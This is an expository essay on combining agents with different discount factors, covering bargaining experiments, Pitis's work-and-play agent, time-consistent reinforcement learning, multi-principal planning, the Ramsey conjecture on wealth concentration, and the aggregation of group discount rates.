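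If the couple used these weights to choose between single treats, their discount factor would be 0.713 instead of 0.632, and they would wait for the 15. Mu and colleagues' rule gives the same figure if the two partners' equivalent delays get equal weight. Using the weights this way further assumes that influence gained by bargaining over a pie carries over to decisions about when to eat it.

Evidence that patience brings bargaining power is fairly recent, and the effect looks small. In an experiment that the economist Paola Manzini published in 2001, people learned their opponents' measured discount factors before making an offer, but their offers were basically unrelated to those factors.

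Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, created differences in patience instead of measuring them. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The players with weekly delays did better, as the theory predicts, but their average advantage was less than 3.5% of the amount at stake. About half of all first proposals offered an equal split. The advantage was no longer significant when all payments were delayed by an extra week from the start, so it seems to have depended on the possibility of immediate payment.

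In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) also found that fairness affected the results. They could explain what their players did only by allowing for learning and for a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

### Bargaining each period over a shared stock

Rubinstein's game ends once the players agree on how to divide a single pie. Members who save together have to bargain again in the next period, over a stock whose size depends on what they agreed in this one. Sorger (2006), in *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset*, models this by having the members use the Nash solution in every period to set how much each of them consumes. The model includes what each member would get without an agreement, which can therefore depend on how the members would treat the asset if talks failed.

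In the example of Ada and Bertha's inheritance, suppose that each sister now consumes her own part of what they take out. The stock, its return and the sisters' preferences are the same as before. Suppose also that if they ever failed to agree, each would take what she wanted from the stock from then on, and that they expect to make the same kind of bargain in every later period.

| How the stock is run | Ada takes each period | Bertha takes each period | Stock left after ten periods |
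|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 44% | 11% | 0.4 |
| Nash bargain every period | 37% | 5% | 5.5 |
| Replanning with equal weights | 14% | 14% | 48 |

The bargain has the same result as giving Ada 88% of the weight. Ada can threaten to raid the stock, which would hurt Bertha much more than Ada, because Bertha cares about the periods when little would be left. Bertha therefore gives up more than half of what she could take at once, in return for some restraint by Ada. Both sisters gain from the agreement, Bertha by the equivalent of 29% more consumption in every period and Ada by 9%.

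The sisters' gains do not depend on the size of the stock, so the weights stay the same and they take the same shares each time. They always act as they expected to, but the patient sister never comes to control the saving rate.

Ada's advantage comes from the assumption about what happens without an agreement. If each sister would instead leave with her own account, Ada could not threaten Bertha's savings.

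In *Divide and Invest*, Flamini (2020) finds that patience can weaken a member even without the threat of a raid. In her model, two players take turns making offers as in Rubinstein's game, but each offer covers how much to invest and how to divide the rest. Neither player consumes anything until they agree.

When the return on investment is low, the more patient player usually consumes the larger share when she proposes, as in Rubinstein's game. When the return is high, she wants to invest much more than her partner does, so she must let him consume more to get him to agree. In one of Flamini's examples, the players' discount factors between periods of production are 0.5 and 0.7. Once each unit of capital yields at least 1.7 units in the next period, the patient player demands a smaller share for herself than the impatient one does.

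Flamini finds that if a very impatient player becomes slightly more patient, both players may propose to invest less. He can now hold out for a better offer, and he uses this stronger bargaining position to consume more. A further increase in his patience leads both players to invest more only when he is closer to his partner in patience. These results hold for players who follow simple rules, consuming and investing fixed proportions of the capital. Flamini does not rule out equilibria with more complicated rules.

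## An artificial agent with a work goal and a play goal

Pitis shows what can go wrong when a designer gives an artificial agent several goals. In his example, the agent must work or play in each period. The play goal earns 0.5 per period of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The work goal earns 0.3 per period of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two goals' discounted totals with equal weights, and its choice in one period doesn't affect its later options or rewards.

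| Plan | Value to the play goal | Value to the work goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

At the start, the agent's best plan is to play once and then work. It values playing in the first period at 0.5, in the second at 0.25 and in the third at 0.125. The corresponding values for working are 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243, so playing is worth more only in the first period.

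However, if the agent replans each period, it treats each new period as the first. It plays, plans to start work in the next period, and then plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst plan in the table, even though at any point it would have rated working for ever three times as highly. The impatient goal therefore determines everything the agent does. If the agent could commit to a plan, the patient goal would determine everything it does after the first period.

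### Markovian reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its designer usually describes the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. Together, these determine the reward and the probability of each next state.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A delivery robot that earns 5 for every parcel has a Markovian reward. If it earns 5 only for the first parcel of the day, the reward depends on history, unless the state records whether the robot has already delivered one that day.

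Many researchers assume that a designer can express any goal as a discounted sum of Markovian rewards, an idea they call the reward hypothesis. With such rewards and a single discount factor, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action every time in a given state. The agent that works and plays has only one state, so this policy either always plays or always works. Always playing is best if play earns more per period, and always working is best if work does. If the two earn the same, all plans tie. So playing once and then always working can't be the agent's single best plan under any Markovian reward.

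Tossing a weighted coin in every period wouldn't help either. An agent that plays with probability p in each period gets 3 − 2p from the two original goals, so it does best by never playing (p = 0).

### Why the discount factors would have to be equal

A different way of combining the goals might seem to offer an escape. Pitis closes it off by proving that no composite can meet four requirements for every set of goals:

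- The composite and each of its goals rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. This follows if their preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include the independence principle that Garrabrant rejects.
- The composite and each of its goals are time consistent.
- If every goal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the composite.
- The composite can handle any combination of goals, and each goal makes some difference to its preferences.

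The third requirement is weaker than unanimity. Pitis chose it so that a composite could deliberately go against one of its members, such as a sociopath.

The first and third requirements imply, by a theorem of John Harsanyi's, that the composite values any plan at a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Now take two plans that start with the same action today and differ from tomorrow on. Suppose that tomorrow the difference between them will be worth D₁ to the first goal and D₂ to the second. The composite can calculate what the difference is worth today in two ways. It can discount each goal's part and then add them:

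w₁δ₁D₁ + w₂δ₂D₂

Or it can add the parts as they will stand tomorrow and discount the sum by a factor δ of its own:

δ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Consistency requires the same answer both ways. When the plans differ only for the first goal, δ must equal δ₁ because D₂ is zero, and when they differ only for the second, δ must equal δ₂. The two goals must therefore have the same discount factor.

Lotteries provide the pairs of plans that the proof needs. For example, a coin toss between playing for ever and working for ever is worth 0.5 to the play goal, and so is playing once and then working. The coin toss is worth 1.5 to the work goal, while playing once and then working is worth 2.7. The two options differ only in their value to the work goal, so the composite must discount the difference by 0.9. If the coin toss is replaced with a 10% chance of playing for ever and a 90% chance of working for ever,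 both options are worth 2.7 to the work goal, but the lottery is worth 0.1 to the play goal and the plan is worth 0.5. The composite must now discount the difference by 0.5, and it cannot have both discount factors.

Under the Jackson–Yariv theorem, a composite can be consistent by copying one member. Pitis's fourth requirement, that every goal must count, rules this out. But both results assume time invariance. In Pitis's proof, it enters through the assumption that preferences about the future do not depend on the past, rather than as an axiom.

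### One remembered number per goal

If the composite drops that assumption, it can meet the other requirements. Pitis proves that it must then multiply each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after every period. Millner and Heal derive the same shifting-weights rule from other axioms. The play and work goals each start with a weight of 1, and after one period their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing now counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned.

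The reward is no longer Markovian, because the same action in the same state counts for less at some times than at others. A designer can make it Markovian again by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. Storing the whole history would be impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but Pitis's rule needs only one number for each goal. This number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by δᵢ/δ after each period, where δᵢ is the goal's discount factor and δ is the composite's.

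The axioms do not fix δ. Pitis suggests setting it to the highest factor among the goals, or rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, and leaves the choice open as a question of values. If δ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1, and the weight on play falls to 0.56 after one period and 0.31 after two. A period of play then earns 0.5 at first, then 0.28, then 0.15, while a period of work always earns 0.3.

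Pitis motivates the rule by arguing that the agent must keep track of past play so that it earns nothing for playing repeatedly. But if the discount factors are constant, the remembered numbers depend only on how much time has passed, like Ada's falling weight. They reflect the agent's past actions only if the discount factors depend on what it does, which Pitis's theorem allows.

Feinberg and Shwartz, working in operations research, had found earlier that adding the time step to the state is enough to reduce problems with several discount factors to ordinary ones. Their paper, *Mixed Criteria*, was concerned more with machines and costs than with people. For instance, the price of computer components falls at one rate and the value of money at another, so a firm that plans around both has two discount factors. An earlier paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*,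 proves that policies without memory can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount, even if they randomise. With finitely many states and actions, there is also an optimal policy that eventually stops changing. For the agent that works and plays, the policy stops changing after one period.

### Letting later periods have a say

Pitis himself points out a drawback of consistency. If the agent must always do what it planned at the start, its first-period preferences determine everything it ever does. That may be acceptable over a week, but he sees no reason why a generation should have to carry out the preferences of its ancestors.

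Giving every later period some weight does not solve the problem. If infinitely many periods have positive weights that add up to a finite total, a finite number of early periods must have nearly all the weight. Ignoring time altogether, by choosing the fixed policy that is best on average over all periods, doesn't work either. Here that policy is to work forever, but playing once at the start would make the first period better off without harming any later one.

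Pitis therefore looks for rules that are almost consistent. One is to let the agent commit for only N periods, after which the remembered numbers reset to 1. This loses little value as measured from the first period, because what happens after the reset has little weight there. Playing once and working for 25 periods is already worth more than 3.00 by that measure, whatever comes next. The drawback is that the agent plays at the start of every block of N periods.

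His preferred rule, historical discounting, lets the influence of the past fade gradually. After each period the agent updates the number for each goal to

η × (old number × δᵢ/δ) + (1 − η) × (the goal's weight in the current period)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it replans from scratch. With δ = 0.9 and unchanging goals, the agent works as soon as the number for play drops below 0.6. It plays once and then works if η is above 0.9, plays for a few periods first if η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and plays for ever if η is lower still. A modest amount of respect for past plans is therefore not enough to stop the procrastination.

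Pitis tests the rule on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten periods, a preference for occasional play gradually replaces the original play goal. The new preference has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine periods.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 | 2.635 |
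| 0.5 | Plays for 3 periods, then every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first period loses less than 0.1% of its achievable value, and the agent still acts on its new preference eventually. Pitis concludes that the rule captures almost all the value for each decision maker, but his figures cover only the first. After ten periods, when its preferences have fully changed, the agent would value playing immediately and then every ten periods at about 3.31. With η = 0.98, it has to wait another 41 periods to play, which lowers the value to about 3.00. With η = 0.9, it waits five periods and the value is 3.18. The lower setting looks like the better compromise, though it reduces the first period's value by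 3%.

### Freezing the short-term reward or equalising it

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, uses the same structure to describe a person. The person has a long-term reward with a high discount factor and a short-term reward, for things like food and drugs, with a low discount factor. The person replans every turn, and so drops long-term plans when a short-term reward comes along. Armstrong asks which consistent reward should replace the person's inconsistent one, and finds a problem with each obvious candidate.

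The first option is to freeze the reward as it stands on a particular day. The weights then shift as they do under Pitis's rule. With discount factors of 0.5 for the short-term reward and 0.9 for the long-term one, the short-term reward keeps about 5% of its relative weight after five turns and 0.3% after ten. Armstrong objects that this almost entirely destroys one of the two things the person cares about.

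The second is to give both rewards the same discount factor, which has the opposite fault. If the play goal discounted by 0.9, as the work goal does, playing for ever would be worth 5 and working for ever 3. The agent would play for ever, as it did when it procrastinated, but now it would be following its plan. Lowering the work goal's factor to 0.5 instead gives the same result, because playing for ever is then worth 1 and working for ever 0.6. The designer could compensate by cutting the play reward to 0.1 per period, which would make playing for ever worth 1 again at a discount factor of 0.9, but then the agent would never play.

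Armstrong's third suggestion is to look at how the person lives instead of at her discount factors. Some people see their indulgences as sins they would gladly lose, while others see them as quirks that are part of who they are. For the second kind of person, the designer would choose a new reward that produces roughly the same mix of short-term and long-term pleasures more efficiently. This seems reasonable for someone who is occasionally tempted. It would fail for an agent that can play in every period, because that agent has only ever played, and a reward that reproduced its habits would keep it playing.

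In a comment on Armstrong's post, Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition. If an agent must design its successor now, the successor that scores best by the agent's current utility function is usually one with the same function. On this view, what worries Armstrong isn't a loss, because the person who freezes her reward places almost no value on short-term pleasures in the distant future.

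The argument is sound for an agent that designs its own successor, but it works equally well on any date. If the person waits until tomorrow, then by the same reasoning she should freeze tomorrow's weights, and the successor will play once more before it starts work. Kosoy's reply explains why a person would choose to freeze her reward, but it gives an outside designer no reason to favour her preferences on one day over her preferences on another. Pitis raises this objection against full consistency.

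### Agents that know they will change their plans

An agent might be unable to commit and still foresee what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, study this case for an agent that has a single stream of rewards and may discount differently as it ages. They begin with an agent that doesn't foresee its own later choices. It can collect a reward once, and the reward grows as it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current period and the next one and ignores everything later. In each period it prefers to wait for the next, slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

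Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time consistent exactly when its weights on the remaining periods always stay proportional to the weights it gave those periods at the start. Constant discount factors satisfy this condition, but so do others. For example, an agent could give period t a weight of 1/t², whatever the agent's age. Its discount factor for waiting one more period is then 1/4 in the first period and 0.83 in the tenth. The agent grows more patient with age, so it is not time invariant, but it is time consistent and never breaks a plan. They also prove that if the weights change only slightly from one period to the next, the agent loses only a little by changing its plans.

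An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its future selves as opponents in a game. In one example, the agent can take 4 units of reward now, or take 1 now and leave the next choice to its second self. The second self can then take 3 at once, or take 1 and get 3 a period later. The first self gives the three periods weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the three outcomes are worth 8, 5 and 9 to it. It prefers the last outcome, but the second self gives the last two periods weights of 3 and 1, and will take the 3 at once. The first self knows this, so it takes the 4 now, which is worth 8 to it instead of 5.

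Lattimore and Hutter prove that such games always have an equilibrium, a policy that no single self would gain by departing from, but there may be several. The agent that waited forever has two. In one it is willing to collect only in odd periods and gets 1/2, and in the other it is willing to collect only in even periods and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to build agents that are time consistent.

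Foresight alone does not get the agent to work, because playing now is worth 0.2 more than working now whatever its later selves do. If each self looks only at the current state, they all play. They can do better if they also respond to what earlier selves did. For example, they could adopt the rule "play in the first period, work in every later one, and play for ever once any self has broken the rule". A later self then expects 3.00 if it works and 1.00 if it plays, so it works. The threat to play for ever is credible, because each self does best to play if all the others do. The rule lets the agent follow its best plan without any outside commitment, but playing for ever is also an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one the agent will settle on.

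Computing an equilibrium can be difficult. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an equilibrium without randomness may not exist, even with finitely many states. The guarantee from 2013 covers policies that can depend on the agent's whole history, whereas most later work looks for policies that depend only on the current state. Cao and Wang give the agent a small bonus for randomising and prove that an equilibrium remains as the bonus shrinks to zero.

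Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the agent's policy with a better response to what its future selves would do under the old one. It converges quickly if the agent discounts heavily. In a two-state example with weak discounting, it can alternate between two policies forever, even though there is only one equilibrium. Equilibria can therefore be harder to compute for patient agents. The field is still young, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) notes that almost all reinforcement learning in continuous time assumes consistent preferences.

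### Planning for two hotel owners

The most direct successor to Pitis's work, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), concerns an agent that acts for several people. In one example, a hotel earns its two owners, Alice and Bob, $3 million each per year. They can expand it in any year. Each owner pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The agent maximises the sum of their discounted payoffs.

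| Plan | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year, then expand | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years, then expand | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years, then expand | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to expand, but the best joint plan is to expand after two years, which gives a total of 14.11. An agent that decides afresh each year with equal weights never expands, because it always wants to wait two more years. A policy without memory can do a little better by expanding with a probability of 1/4 each year, which gives a total of 13.67, but the agent has to count the years to follow the best plan.

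Bahmani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A best plan needs no memory beyond a step counter, and after a finite number of steps it follows the most patient principal's preferences. The less patient principals' preferences then only break ties, in order of patience. Computing the plan is fast unless some of the discount factors are very close together. Restricting the agent to policies without memory makes the problem harder. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

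The most patient principal may have to wait a long time for control. In one family of examples, two principals have discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, and the agent is guaranteed to do what the more patient one wants only after 762 steps. At the start, both principals value a unit of reward received that late at less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ units.

This work makes the committed plan much easier to find, but it doesn't answer Pitis's objection. The agent serves Alice and Bob's preferences as they stood in the first year. After two years both owners still have their original discount factors, and if they added up their payoffs again with equal weights, they would tell the agent to wait.

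A step counter also helps agents that learn from experience. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues built a deep-learning agent that imitated hyperbolic discounting by learning values under many discount factors at once. Their agent had to act the same way every time it was in a given state, so it could not follow plans that depended on the time. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) let the policy depend on the time too, and their agent got better results on Atari games. They made it consistent in the way Kosoy recommends, by judging every later decision by the agent's initial preferences.

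A learning system can use several discount factors without having several members. *Short-to-Long* (2026) trains separate networks to predict rewards over shorter horizons because their predictions are useful features for a network with a longer horizon. The agent still has one objective and one discount factor for choosing its actions. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, each objective of a tool-using agent can have its own discount factor, as in Pitis's example. The method starts with the objectives separate because usually no single policy is best for all of them.

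So far, designers have little guidance on how to merge the preferences of people with different time horizons. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists this problem among the open challenges for systems meant to serve a whole society. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) treats a firm or a government as a body whose members discount the future differently, and looks for behaviour that does reasonably well under all of their valuations rather than merging them.

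## An economy in which each member owns its savings

The members of a composite agent can decide separately. In a market economy, each household owns its savings and spends or invests them as it likes, without a vote, a planner or a bargain. The households still affect one another, because the return on each one's savings depends on how much they have saved in total.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked where such an economy would end up. He considered discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and left it out of much of the paper, but on the last two pages he let families discount at different rates. He treated each family as living forever.

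Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save, and their consumption rises over time, while families whose discount rate is above it run down their wealth and consume less over time. The economy can therefore reach equilibrium only when the first group has so much that extra income is no use to them, which Ramsey called bliss, and the second cannot consume any less and stay alive. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

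Economists call this the Ramsey conjecture. Ramsey's argument describes an economy in a steady state but does not show that an economy would reach one. His thrifty class could also be large, because every family with a discount rate below the interest rate stops saving once it reaches bliss. Later economists dropped the assumption that bliss can be reached, which shrinks the thrifty class to the most patient family.

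### Why only the most patient household keeps its capital

Suppose Ada and Bertha still have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, but each now earns a wage and keeps her own savings. Their economy produces 20√K units per period from a capital stock of K units, and the capital does not wear out. One more unit of capital adds 10/√K to output, so the return R is 1 + 10/√K. With competitive markets, the owners of capital receive half of output, and the sisters split the other half equally as wages.

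Saving lowers the return, because each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. If a sister expects the return and her wage to stay the same, she adds to her savings when δR is above 1 and runs them down when it is below 1.

| Capital stock | Return R | Ada, who needs 2 | Bertha, who needs 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.25 | saves | saves |
| 400 | 1.50 | runs down her savings | saves |
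| 1,600 | 1.25 | runs down her savings | keeps her savings steady |
| 2,500 | 1.20 | runs down her savings | runs down her savings |

Only Bertha is willing to hold capital permanently at a return of 1.25, so the economy has a steady state only at 1,600 units of capital, all owned by her. Output is then 800. Bertha earns 400 from her capital and each sister earns a wage of 200, so Ada consumes 200 per period and Bertha consumes 600.

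Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that this holds in general when households cannot borrow. There is exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes its wage. If a less patient household instead held a constant amount of capital, its δR would have to equal 1. The most patient household's δR would then be above 1, so it would still be saving and the economy would not be in a steady state.

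Ada's patience has no effect on this outcome. If her discount factor were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the capital stock, the return and both sisters' consumption would be the same. Bertha's patience determines how much the economy saves, and Ada gains from that saving although she saves nothing herself. If Bertha's discount factor were 0.9, she would go on saving until the return fell to 1.11. The capital stock would then be 8,100 and Ada's wage would be 450.

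### How the others lose theirs

It took much longer to show that households starting with some capital would end up like this. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved it for a version of Becker's economy in which time is continuous, as in Ramsey's. From some date on, the most patient household owns all the capital, no matter how it was divided at the start. The return, the wage and everyone's consumption then approach their steady-state levels.

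Impatient households run out of capital at a definite date because they have wages. Suppose Ada starts with savings of 1,000 and is one of many households, so her spending doesn't affect the return of 1.25 or her wage of 200. With logarithmic utility, she wants to consume 0.5 × 1.25 = 62.5% as much in each period as in the one before. She consumes 848, 530, 331 and 207 units in the first four periods, which uses up her savings, and then 200 in each later period. She would prefer to consume more in the early periods and less than her wage later, but she would need a loan to do so.

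The proof uses the same fact. If an impatient household always held some capital, its consumption would have to fall towards zero. But a household that earns a wage would never choose this, because it would be better off spending the wage. Each impatient household must therefore run out of capital at some point. Mitra and Sorger then show that in continuous time it eventually stops accumulating capital.

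If households can borrow, the impatient ones also lose their wages to interest. At a return of 1.25, a wage of 200 in every future period is worth 200/0.25 = 800 today, so Ada can borrow up to 800. The interest on a debt of 800 equals her whole wage. Her consumption keeps falling by 37.5% per period as her debt approaches 800, and Bertha ends up consuming almost all of the economy's output.

This is the outcome that Bewley proved for efficient plans. According to Mitra and Sorger, the impatient households' consumption in his model reaches zero after a finite time. With logarithmic utility, it only approaches zero. Ramsey's improvident families stop at subsistence because he assumed they could borrow only an amount that left them enough to live on after paying the interest. If Ada needs 50 units to live on, her borrowing limit is 600.

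Ada would choose this at the start, because she values early consumption so highly that a ban on borrowing would make her worse off by her own reckoning. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, notes that the outcome is efficient and that, if households begin with equal capital and earnings, none of them would prefer another's lifetime plan, but he still finds the outcome troubling. People may reasonably care about how unequal households become, as well as how fair the plans looked at the outset. Also, if each "household" is a family line, the later members of an impatient family did not choose to be born into it.

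### Economies that move in steps

In models with discrete time periods, the steady state is the same, but the economy may never settle into it. Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias proved in 1987 that every household except the most patient one must repeatedly return to zero capital, though these households may build up savings again in between. In an example by Michael Stern, the impatient households' capital does not shrink towards zero over time. In another, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

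Fluctuating wages can have this effect because they give impatient people a reason to save. Suppose Ada's wage is 400 in one period and 100 in the next, and the return is 1.25. Saving the first unit lowers her utility today by 1/400 and adds 0.5 × 1.25/100 = 1/160, so she saves despite her impatience. The capital stock and the wage can jump from one period to the next in discrete time, but can change only gradually in continuous time.

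These examples don't seem to seriously threaten the conjecture. They need particular production functions, and economists have found several conditions that rule them out. One is that the total income from capital always rises with the capital stock, as it does in the sisters' economy. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* mentions another by Kirill Borissov, who restored convergence by having firms pay wages before production instead of after.

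The choice of time scale also affects whether the economy wastes resources. Mitra and Sorger prove that in continuous time, no change to an equilibrium's investment path could raise total consumption at some dates without lowering it at others. In discrete time, some equilibria fail this test. An equilibrium can pass it even when the sisters could both gain from a trade. At a return of 1.25 they could, because Ada would pay more for a loan than Bertha would require to make one.

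### Death, newcomers and taxes

The conjecture depends much more heavily on the assumption that families live for ever and never change. Ramsey himself considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people then save when young and spend when old, while impatient people borrow and repay. Each type's average wealth stays constant, though it may be negative for the impatient, and nobody lives long enough to accumulate all the wealth.

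*Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which a fixed fraction of people die each period. Each heir inherits the dead person's wealth but not their patience, and draws a new discount factor at random. The risk of death also makes people less willing to save. If that risk is 5% per period, Bertha's effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and she adds to her capital only if the return is above about 1.32.

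In this economy, people who live long enough can retire on their investments if they are patient, but have only their wages if they are impatient. Large fortunes regularly pass to heirs who spend them, so the distribution of wealth stabilizes with many owners. Patient people are richer on average. Andolfatto and Redekop believe that they can match any distribution of wealth by choosing the right distribution of patience. A match is therefore weak evidence for the model, although they add that its predictions become much more specific once it accounts for age.

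The assumption that heirs draw their patience independently of their parents also matters. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that such traits persist strongly across generations and that patient people have more children. They argue that patient families have therefore made up a growing share of the population, and that this explains why real interest rates have fallen over millennia. In their account, this growth in numbers adds to anything the patient gain by saving.

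Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, assume that households live forever but that new ones arrive with no wealth. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, such an economy has a single stationary equilibrium. Depending on the economy, either only the most patient households own capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or less patient households own some too.

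Newcomers can make this difference because each one arrives with nothing, which lowers the average wealth of the patient households. For the average to stay constant, the households already there must keep saving, and they do this only if the return is above their threshold. Somewhat less patient households may then also want to save, if their own thresholds are below that return. For example, a household with a discount factor of 0.78 needs a return of about 1.28. It would hold nothing in Becker's steady state with Bertha, but it would save if newcomers kept the return at 1.3. Ada, who needs a return of 2, would still own nothing.

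Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can also move an economy from the first kind of equilibrium to the second, probably because these policies raise the return savers receive. Government bonds, for instance, compete with capital for people's savings. If so, a government can spread ownership more widely without confiscating anything from the patient, though the new owners will be the next most patient households, not the least patient.

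### Patience that depends on wealth

The models so far give every household a fixed discount factor. If people instead became less patient as they consumed more, many different households could coexist, each saving until its discount rate rose to the interest rate. In a survey of these models, Hayashi points out that richer people appear to be more patient, which is a difficulty for this assumption. Models built on that pattern tend to have several steady states, one of which may be a poverty trap.

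In Hayashi's own model, households can pay to become more patient, for instance through education, and their patience decays if they stop paying. Society still divides in two. Households that start with enough wealth and patience keep investing in both, while the others stop paying, become less patient and run down their savings. He proves this for an economy with a constant return on capital and shows that it also holds if the return diminishes slowly enough.

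The evidence fits a mild version of the conjecture. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2019) measured people's discounting in experiments with real payments and found a large association with their wealth in Danish administrative records. Patient people saving more would explain this association, but the association alone cannot show whether patience causes wealth or wealth causes patience, and in Hayashi's model each affects the other. The finding also falls far short of one household owning everything.

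### The group's discount rate

Someone studying Ada and Bertha's economy from outside might try to describe it as one imaginary consumer, which economists call a representative agent. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) worked out how such an agent would discount the future. Their model leaves out production. The group has a given income at each date and divides it efficiently among members who consume separately, as if they had traded in a market with free borrowing and lending.

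They prove that the group's discount rate at any date is a weighted average of its members' rates. The weights are proportional to the members' tolerance for fluctuations in consumption, which is

T(c) = −u′(c)/u″(c)

where u″ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. A member with a high tolerance does not much mind consuming more at one time and less at another. Tolerance matters because a group that shifts income from one date to another mostly changes the consumption of its most tolerant members. A patient member who insisted on the same consumption every year would have no influence on the group's rate, since he would take no part in the shift.

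People usually tolerate a given swing in consumption better as they consume more. Under efficient sharing, the impatient members consume most of the income early on and the patient members consume most of it later. The weight therefore shifts to the patient members over time, and the group's discount rate falls towards the lowest of any member's rate.

Gollier and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two members whose discount rates are 20% and 5% a year. They rescale the members' utilities so that a constant stream counts equally for both, and assume both are very tolerant of fluctuations. The table also applies the same formula to the more ordinary case of logarithmic utility.

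| Years from now | Impatient member's share of consumption, logarithmic utility | Group's rate | Impatient member's share, very tolerant members | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 17.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 65% | 14.8% | 100% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 47% | 12.1% | 24% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 17% | 7.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The very tolerant members practically take turns consuming, so the group's rate drops from 20% to 5% within a few years. With logarithmic utility, the rate falls gradually. If tolerance did not depend on consumption, the weights and the group's rate would stay constant.

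In a large population, the group's discount rate can keep falling indefinitely. Gollier and Zeckhauser also consider a group whose members' discount rates average 5%, with a few very high rates and many close to zero. With the utility function and weights they choose, the group's rate t years from now is 3/(t + 40). It starts at 7.5%, above the average, because the impatient members consume the most at first. It falls to 3% after 60 years and about 2% after 100. The consumption of any member whose own rate is above zero eventually falls, because someone else is always more patient.

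The members of this economy never break a plan, even though the group's falling discount rate makes it look present-biased. With logarithmic utility, the group discounts year ten at 12.1% when it looks ahead from the start, and it uses the same rate when year ten arrives. The rate does not return to 17% because the patient member owns more by then. Private ownership prevents reversals here, as separate accounts did for the sisters' inheritance. A government that restarted the schedule at 17% each year would reverse its decisions, as Constantine and Patience did.

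Gollier and Zeckhauser recommend that groups use the lower rates to judge investments that pay off in the distant future, since patient members will receive most of the benefit. This assumes that the impatient members have sold their claims on the distant future for more consumption now. If the group cannot redistribute consumption in this way, the falling rate needs another justification, such as adding up members' utilities when everyone consumes together.

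### Values that invest

The same reasoning may apply to the motives within people as well as to people. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2014) treats people and organisations as mixtures of conflicting values. A value, such as a moral theory or one person's self-interest, controls a resource when someone uses the resource to serve that value. Christiano asks which values will control most of the world's resources in the long run.

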